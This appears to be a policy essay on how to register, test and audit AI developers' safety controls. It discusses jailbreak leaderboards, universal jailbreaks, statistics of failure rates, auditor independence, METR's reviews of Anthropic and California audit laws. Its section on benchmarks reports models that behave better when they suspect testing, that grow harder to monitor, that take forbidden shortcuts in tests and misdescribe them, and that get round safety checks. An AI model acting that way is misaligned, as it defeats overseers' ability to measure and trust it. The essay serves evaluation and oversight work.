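| Model version and deployment | Name of the service | Public report for each new model | To the AI Office |
| Implementation status | Company's answers | Company's description | To the AI Office |
| Evidence and test result | Badge or certificate, no test figures | Public summary of risk assessments | To the AI Office, in detail |
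| Assessor and funding | Outside audit at Level 2, no funding | Whether outsiders took part | Outside evaluators' reports, where available |
| Assurance level | Level 1 or 2 | None | None |
| Date, expiry and voiding events | Date, and a label after expiry | Release date | Conditions that would undo the company's reasoning |
| Exceptions and incidents | Gaps that the company admits | Incidents, in confidence to the state | Limits of safeguards, to the AI Office |

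With fairly little work, a registry could copy the controls from a developer's SB 53 framework and the model details from its transparency report. This would also weaken the complaint that another disclosure scheme would add a lot of paperwork. But these documents mostly describe a company or a model as a whole. None of the three schemes gives the public the number of successful attacks on a particular safeguard, so the most useful figure in Developer A's entry would have to come from a new assessment.

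### Secrecy

Whether a published detail helps an attacker depends largely on how easily they could find it out anyway. Anyone who asks Developer A's service a dangerous question will discover its filter within a minute, but publishing the wording that gets round the filter could save an attacker weeks of work. If the test requests were published, Developer A could also train its model to refuse those particular requests, and anyone who reused them would then learn very little.

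Protecting a company from its rivals is a weaker reason for secrecy. A good filter may have cost a lot to develop, and the company has a fair claim to keep the design secret, but the failure rate reveals hardly anything about how the filter works. Companies don't always separate the two reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company may redact or summarise its disclosures about safeguards "to protect intellectual property or safety". Unless OpenAI says which reason applies, a reader can't judge whether an omission is justified.

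One remedy is to give a reason for every redaction and let some outsiders see more than others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of openness for research, which a registry could borrow. At the first level, everything is public. At the second, researchers remove the dangerous details and log the reason. At the third, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms. At the fourth, they register that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it when the risk has fallen. Developer A combines these methods. Its entry gives the reason for withholding the material, Assessor B has seen the material, and an outline of the evasion method is due after the fix.

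Kolt and colleagues would sort information by who receives it. Only governments would see how a company builds its models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers contribute their own, which gives companies a reason to join. But Kolt and colleagues concede that the sorting can be difficult, since a technique for aligning a model may be both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable. The arrangement would also do little for customers and insurers, who aren't among the recipients.

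A registry could instead publish the conclusion without the method, roughly as the Valid-AI-ted badge does. But if companies can withhold the method, then the evidence, then the exceptions, the registry ends up listing only badges, and customers are back to trusting whoever issued them. Tiered access has a milder version of the same problem, because only a small group can see the evidence and the company may have helped to choose them.

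The best answer to this objection is to give less credit to claims whose evidence is kept secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a way to do this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors with sensitive evidence could show it to a confidential panel and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions, but their claim would count as having "strong but qualified" support. A paper whose main finding depended on evidence in the most restricted tier wouldn't be suitable as an empirical safety paper. The panel would also check whether the material was really sensitive, since authors are expected to game the tiers, for instance by exaggerating the danger to avoid the work of publishing.

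A registry could do something similar by capping the assurance level of any entry whose evidence no outsider has seen. It could also require companies to disclose the scope, the numbers of attempts and failures, the dates and who paid the assessor. These details are of little use to an attacker, and a customer needs all of them to compare Developer A with a rival.

Known exceptions are harder to handle. One way around Developer A's safeguards still works. Leaving it out of the entry would mislead insurers, but describing it in full would be reckless because attackers could use it. Developer A's entry therefore records that the method exists and omits the details, although even this tells attackers there is something to find. The compromise is defensible for a few weeks but much less so for a year, so the fix has a deadline, and the entry becomes void if Developer A misses it.

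## Comparing developers by their documents and by tests

Suppose Developer A and Developer B both publish entries for the same control, and a hospital wants to know whose safeguards are better. The hospital could read and grade everything the two companies have published, or it could pay people to attack both services and count how often they get through. Public benchmarks mostly do one or the other. Reading is cheaper and covers things an attacker wouldn't notice, such as who may overrule the safety team, but the grades largely reflect what the companies promise. Testing shows which attacks the safeguards stop, but only among those someone thought to try.

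### Grading the documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, other groups' research and a survey of the companies. One domain also includes models' scores on public safety tests.

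Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth nothing. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Every company got its lowest or joint-lowest grade for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The experts found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that hardly any had a genuinely independent review of its safety testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came too close to a danger threshold.

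The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each expert decides, for example, how much a bug bounty should count relative to an outside review. It keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't report how closely the experts agreed, but its summaries show that they sometimes disagreed. When companies had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some experts saw little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. Small gaps in the ranking therefore mean very little. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, and the institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text (a C+ is worth 2.3).

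Some of the indicators may matter to an investor but have little to do with safeguards, and meeting them would not stop an attack. For example, a company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey, or for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

The survey is also the clearest sign of how the companies have responded. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition. The institute admits it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

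In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI read a single kind of document much more closely. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

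The researchers have a good answer to the objection that the median is low because their standard is unrealistic, given that the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied its competitors' best-scoring commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily call those commitments impossible, because a competitor has already put each one in writing.

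Within risk treatment, the part of the study about safeguards, companies scored lowest on assurance processes. The researchers use this phrase more narrowly than auditors do, to mean evidence that a model is safe, mainly from loss of control, even if security and misuse filters aren't enough. The median score was 6%, the highest was OpenAI's 30%, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. No framework scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Developer A's hypothetical pass criterion, which specifies how many failures are permitted, is therefore more specific than anything the researchers found in a real framework.

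One researcher scored three of the study's four parts and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it also means the final figures don't show how often two people scoring separately would agree. Readers can at least challenge individual scores, because the team published its reasoning for all 780.

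The researchers also used their own judgement to set the weights, except that they weighted the four parts equally. That equal weighting can decide the order. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but if the part on risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%.

| Company | Index score | Index grade | Worst domain in the Index | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
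| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Not scored |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not scored |

The two rankings are similar for the five companies they share, but they aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that finished third in SaferAI's study with 24%, a connection the researchers disclose. The study is already partly out of date, since it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

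### Testing what the safeguards stop

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards that works on a wide range of harmful requests. But the effort required had risen a lot. When the institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the later one's.

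Progress was uneven. Some very recent systems still fell to basic attacks that anyone could find, and more capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money a company spends on them, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model has good safeguards.

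The institute's later test of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, shows how hard it is to turn such results into a ranking. SC Media reported that the testers got past the safeguards for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two days, they could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. They warned that the hours they spent do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because they had been short of time and had to adapt their methods.

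FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, set out to provide that comparison. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), it published results for four models it had attacked under identical conditions. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area. The counts below come from its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

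| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the search never succeeded, and the leaderboard can't show which of the two strongest models is better. The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. But the gap between the top two models and the other two is so large that no plausible change in method would close it.

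Developers publish results from outside testers as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes three sets of attacks:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on hacking tasks. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
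- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It got useful information for two of the second hundred.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that company policy allows. Four of those sessions still ended in a working attack, with the help of a second, weaker model. Whether these count as failures depends on the definition of failure, and Anthropic applied its own. In a benchmark, the definition needs to be settled before testing starts and applied by someone other than the developer.

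A test's result can depend on how it defines a failure. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, while the later Astra refused 91.5%. But Sol is one of the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. These results can both be right because OpenAI counted single requests, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in an area. OpenAI also presented its figures as evidence of better training in the model itself, whereas a service's filters can stop the attacks FAR.AI counted even when the model would have answered. A buyer who saw "41% failures" and "no failures" without the definitions would not know which to believe.

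All four developers on FAR.AI's leaderboard also have grades in the Index, and the order is the same: Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, then Google DeepMind, then xAI. With four companies and a tie for first place, a random ranking would match the test results one time in 12, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the documents predict the tests. The grades are a much poorer guide to the size of the gaps. Google DeepMind's score is less than one letter grade below Anthropic's, but FAR.AI's estimated cost of breaking the Google model was at least 50 times lower.

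### Two failures against eight

Developer A's entry records 2 failures in 1,000 attempts. Suppose Developer B takes the same test and fails 8 times. A league table would put Developer A first, with a quarter of Developer B's failure rate.

A clean run, one with no failures, is the easiest to interpret. As in the calculation for Developer A's 300 requests, zero failures in *n* independent attempts puts the failure rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 0.1% for 3,000 attempts, but about 3% for the 100 attempts in Gray Swan's clean run on plainly harmful questions.

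When there are some failures, statisticians can calculate an interval of rates that fit the result reasonably well. These are the exact binomial intervals, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Observed rate | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 95% interval | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0.35% to 1.57% |

A true rate of 0.5% would fit both. But two results can differ convincingly even when their intervals overlap a little, so it is better to ask how often two equally good developers would end up this far apart by luck.

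There were ten failures in total. If the developers are equally good, each failure was about as likely to fall on one as on the other, like a coin toss. The chance that ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

Fisher's exact test, the standard version of this calculation, gives the same answer to two decimal places. Luck alone would produce a gap like this about one time in nine, and researchers usually require less than one in 20. A cruder test that relies on the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.057, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated gap between the two developers is 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.22, which just includes zero.

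Developer A is probably better on these figures, but they aren't strong enough to support a published ranking. If the true rates were 0.2% and 0.8%, the test would need about 2,500 attempts per developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing nine developers also involves 36 pairs, and testing every pair at the usual threshold would be expected to produce about two false differences even if all nine were equally good. A careful benchmark operator would publish the intervals and put Developers A and B in the same band.

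### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Developer A's result violates that assumption, because a single method of evasion caused both failures.

Suppose testers send 3,000 requests, made up of 100 variations on each of 30 methods, and all the variations of a method succeed or fail together. If no request succeeds, the test shows only that 30 methods failed. The upper limit on the control's failure rate is then about 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent requests would give. Real variations are less uniform, so the true limit lies somewhere between these figures, but readers can't tell where if a benchmark reports only the number of requests. It should also report the number of distinct methods.

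The problem gets worse when an attacker finds a method that works, because they will use it again, and the chance of success on the next attempt may jump from 0.2% to nearly 100%. If Developer B's eight failures were unrelated and nobody could reproduce them, while Developer A's two came from a method anyone could reuse, Developer B might well have the safer service despite failing four times as often.

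In FAR.AI's results, the failure rate depends on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Each model had the same safeguards against both kinds of attack, so neither model has a single failure rate.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Using developers' own figures, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that prompt injection, a common type of attack, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per try. A developer could truthfully publish the 7% figure even though attackers can try more than once.

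For these reasons it often makes more sense to measure the effort an attacker needs, in hours or money, than the share of attempts that fail. The AI Security Institute's figures, which rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, show how much more effort an attack took, which a percentage wouldn't. But one team breaking one system once is a sample of one, and a different team might have been luckier. The figures can also go out of date suddenly. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, earlier measurements in hours of expert labour are a much weaker guide to the effort an attack would take today.

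People outside the test can also find ways around safeguards quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic had to suspend the model. It has since put Fable 5 back on sale. The episode suggests that a benchmark result, like Developer A's entry, should lapse when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, though it doesn't prove that the tests before the launch were careless.

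### How benchmarks stop measuring safety

Developers should fix the weaknesses that testers find, but a good score on old attacks may then show only that the developer has seen them before. OpenAI, for example, checks that GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which is the right response, but it designed those itself.

The usual remedy is to keep the test secret and change it often. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps part of the prompt set for its AILuminate safety benchmark private. But a test becomes less secret with use, because testers have to send their requests to the developer's own service, where the company can record them. Using new requests for each test solves this but makes it harder to compare one year's score with the next. A sensible compromise is to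 repeat a small fixed set for comparison and base the verdict on new requests. If a developer does much better on the old requests than on the new ones, it has probably trained to the test.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they worry about this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are now so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching. Monitoring models in use may not solve this. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Test awareness matters a great deal for controls against loss of human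 oversight, because they concern how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and less for a separate filter that scans every request in the same way.

Models can also spoil a test by breaking its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models took forbidden shortcuts in 8% to 14% of runs, including 67 of 475 for GPT-5.4, in cybersecurity tests where they had to find hidden pieces of text. Because the tests measured ability, cheating could make the models look more capable than they were. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, as they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

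Testers can make the test look more like ordinary work, read the full record of each run and seal off the scoring systems. They can also compare test results with behaviour in real use. Anthropic did this for the model behind Fable 5.1 by monitoring its use inside the company, and found the model getting round safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This comparison helps only if the monitoring catches most of the bad behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test may also recognise monitoring.

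Averages can hide a serious weakness in safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared the work needed to break safeguards for different kinds of harm. Biological misuse took five hours, and other harmful content took 10 minutes. The average is more than two and a half hours, but an attacker who wants the other content needs only 10 minutes. A low overall failure rate can also mislead. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. The attempts exposed about 62,000 harmful behaviours, a failure rate of roughly 3%, but every model was vulnerable.

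A benchmark can publish a separate result for each kind of harm, or cap the overall grade at the worst one. If the Future of Life Institute capped its grades this way, its three leading companies would drop to D+, D+ and D, and the other six would fail. The capped grades would be blunter and arguably more honest, but they would hide real differences among those six. Publishing the worst grade next to the average avoids having to choose between them.

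Counting failures has the same weakness as averaging, because some failures are much worse than others. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. With a scale like this, one severe failure could outweigh a hundred trivial ones. The scale would be more useful if outside testers applied it, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own failures.

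Scoring developers by their documents rewards well-written policies. Amazon got the top score for security measures in SaferAI's study, 74%, largely because its framework describes them in detail over nearly three pages. The researchers say plainly that they scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so the score doesn't show how good Amazon's measures are. xAI's case is more worrying. Its five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon was the best example of its kind in any of the 12 frameworks, but its model was the easiest to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The company had also promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

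Graders can withhold top marks from any safeguard that nobody has tested and deduct marks for broken promises. They can also grade a document by how easily an outsider could check it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did something similar by comparing the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish with their models. The law may also help, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less and to write "may" where they used to write "will". SaferAI's researchers gave lower scores to that kind of wording, so a company that hedges to avoid a fine loses marks for it.

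## Who verifies the entries, with what access and paid by whom

A hospital that looks up Developer A's entry mostly has to assume that the entry is true, as do people who grade published documents. Only Assessor B has examined the evidence behind it. How far the hospital can rely on Assessor B's verdict depends on who chose the assessor, what the assessor could see, and whether it could have reported a failure without losing business.

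### From appointment to withdrawal

Developers usually appoint their own assessors. Experts worry that this weakens the assessors' independence, according to the October 2026 CNA article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A developer that can sound out three assessors before hiring one will soon learn which is the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues would limit this shopping around with standard terms of engagement. They also want assessors to disclose their financial ties and people to observe a waiting period when moving between developers and assessors in either direction.

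After its appointment, Assessor B needs access. For the biology control it needs accounts on all four public routes, plus the settings and logs. It would also learn a lot from talking to engineers in private, since one of them might know that the filter switches off when the servers are overloaded. For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues add the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its decisions. They suggest that a few members of the team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. (Someone would then have to check the summaries, especially if the company ran the AI system.)

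During the examination, the assessor should be able to choose its own measures and widen the scope if its findings call for it. Suppose Assessor B discovers a fifth public route that Developer A left off its list. If the contract covers only the four listed routes, Assessor B may have to ignore the one most likely to be unprotected.

The assessor then reaches a conclusion and shows the company a draft. This is fair because assessors make factual mistakes, but it also lets the company argue for softer wording. One safeguard is to keep the first draft and list every later change.

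The company's influence is hardest to see in what evaluators publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can publicly dispute the redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

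The first tier is a problem for anyone who reads only the published reports. Suppose Developer A's safeguards have a serious flaw that any one reviewer would miss one time in five. If the company commissions five independent reviews and publishes only the clean ones, the chance that it has at least one to publish is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. A registry could deal with this by listing every assessment when it begins, as medical journals require for clinical trials. Readers would then notice that four of the five reviews had never appeared.

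The last stage is withdrawal. Developer A's entry already lapses after certain events. Brundage and colleagues would add automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts, such as the programming interface, so that nobody has to wait for the company to report a change. The assessor also needs the right to withdraw its conclusion if it learns that the company misled it. Otherwise, the badge could stay up for the rest of the six months.

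### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much a reader can safely conclude from them. The third column below shows how the levels apply to Developer A.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the hospital could believe | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly tests a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | This system gave these results, provided the company described it correctly | Yes, this is the peak of current practice |
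| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The safeguards also run as described, and staff can't easily weaken them | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | No important product or internal use has escaped attention | No |
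| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Developer A hasn't hidden or faked anything that would change the verdict | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general. Assessor B's work on the biology control is probably also at AAL-1, although reading the logs from all four routes brings it closer to AAL-2.

The level describes the depth of the audit, not how safe the company is. Auditors working at AAL-2 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Displaying "AAL-2" as a mark of safety would therefore mislead people, so a registry should always show the level next to the audit's result.

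The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 matters because a company can behave differently when it knows it is being examined. Developer A could recognise Assessor B's accounts and apply a stricter filter to them than to everyone else's. Assessor B can easily check for this by opening accounts under other names and comparing the answers, but this doesn't reveal what happens inside the company. To find out whether staff use an unfiltered model, an assessor has to rely on logs that the company keeps, and no one yet has a practical way to prove that such logs are complete.

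The hospital may not need the top levels for the biology control, because it mainly wants to know what the public service will do, and outsiders can test that directly. Loss of human oversight is different because much of the danger may come from models the company uses internally, and the company holds almost all the evidence about those models.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026 with very different levels of access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long chapter on misalignment, meaning a model has aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered the threats sufficiently. Phrases such as "somewhat likely to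 be mitigated" appear throughout.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. This matters to a buyer because a conclusion that depends on a model's limits can fail as soon as a more capable model arrives.

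The reviewers also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a modest review gave outsiders information that was not in the published report.

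The reviewers could not establish whether Anthropic's internal report was accurate, because they worked from that report alone. They could spot a weak step in the argument, but they had no way to find out if a log was incomplete or someone had run a test badly. The review arguably falls short of an AAL-1 audit, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback, which is reassuring about this review. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known about the review.

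METR went much deeper in the work it published on 5 November, and no outsider could have reached its findings from Anthropic's public documents. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

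Readers can't check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

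Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full. McCandlish argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers go faster is a fair reason for redactions on this subject, but it would be much less convincing if a company used it to hide the number of failures in a biology test.

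In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set for itself. If experts with this much access can say only that a crossing is "plausible", the threshold needs to be drafted the way Developer A's pass criterion was.

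Reviews can also change the document under review. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the public version to change as a result. This is useful, but a reviewer who helps repair an argument and then approves it is partly checking its own work. METR handled this sensibly by publishing both the original and the updated review, with an appendix explaining the differences.

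Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection to the language of auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outside groups investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the argument, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are.

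If an assessor publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the assessment was careful. Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible, and even METR published its own investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the prompts and code behind it.

The objection is much weaker for a control like Developer A's, which has a defined test, number of requests and pass mark, so two assessors can run the test and compare results. Cotra is probably right that a certificate for loss of human oversight would be premature, since nobody has written a convincing pass criterion yet. A registry could still list investigations of this kind, as long as it did not label them passes.

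Comparing developers also requires the same people to examine several companies at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of this approach. It examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, over a single four-week window. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

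### Who may act as an assessor

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. California is slowly changing this with two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register.

California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organization, or IVO, according to the final text reproduced on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for revoking it. The law sets no deadline for the first designation and doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

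Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and are free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Grounds for considering suspension include misrepresentations in an audit report, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

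If someone sues Developer A over harm from its model, Developer A could offer an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 as evidence that it took care. The audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case, so the victim could still win.

Earlier drafts went further, with a commission and an "advanced safety standard". The final text contains neither, but some summaries are out of date. GovBuddy's summary, directly above the text of the law, still describes the commission.

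AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor gets | Designation as an IVO | A registration number and a public listing |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 |
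| Check on competence | The agency considers staff, methods and expertise | The auditor supplies specified information |
| Conflicts of interest | No payment tied to results; no dependence on the assessed company | No job talks with the client during the audit; no interest likely to impair independence |
| Penalty | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

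A registered auditor may therefore be no more skilled than an unregistered one. Registration mainly identifies the auditor to the public and gives people somewhere to report misconduct. The IVO label is supposed to indicate expertise, but it is optional.

AB 1405 also became weaker on one point that Brundage and colleagues care about. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans job negotiations only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as that work ends.

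Neither law clearly covers Assessor B's test. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". Since SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, the test might count if Developer A's framework includes the biology control. If the company volunteered the control for a private registry but left it out of the framework, the test might fall outside the definition.

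More importantly for a control registry, SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. The IVO's annual report goes to the agency and the Legislature, and it covers methods, governance, funding and changes to the application. An IVO designated on January 1, 2028 wouldn't have to file one until 2029. The bill also has no rule for an IVO's past audits after the state suspends that IVO. A registry would need its own rule, such as flagging every entry from the suspended IVO until someone else has checked a sample.

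The working groups that SB 813 requires could fill some of these gaps. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which is a reasonable mix, although the engineers' employers will be the auditors' customers. The report due in November 2026 from the governor's expert group may also give the agency a starting point.

International standards already cover one type of assessor. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence, impartiality and other requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard behind many of the STAR entries. But these audits examine how a company manages AI, so a certifier could presumably meet the requirements without employing anyone who knows how to attack a biology filter.

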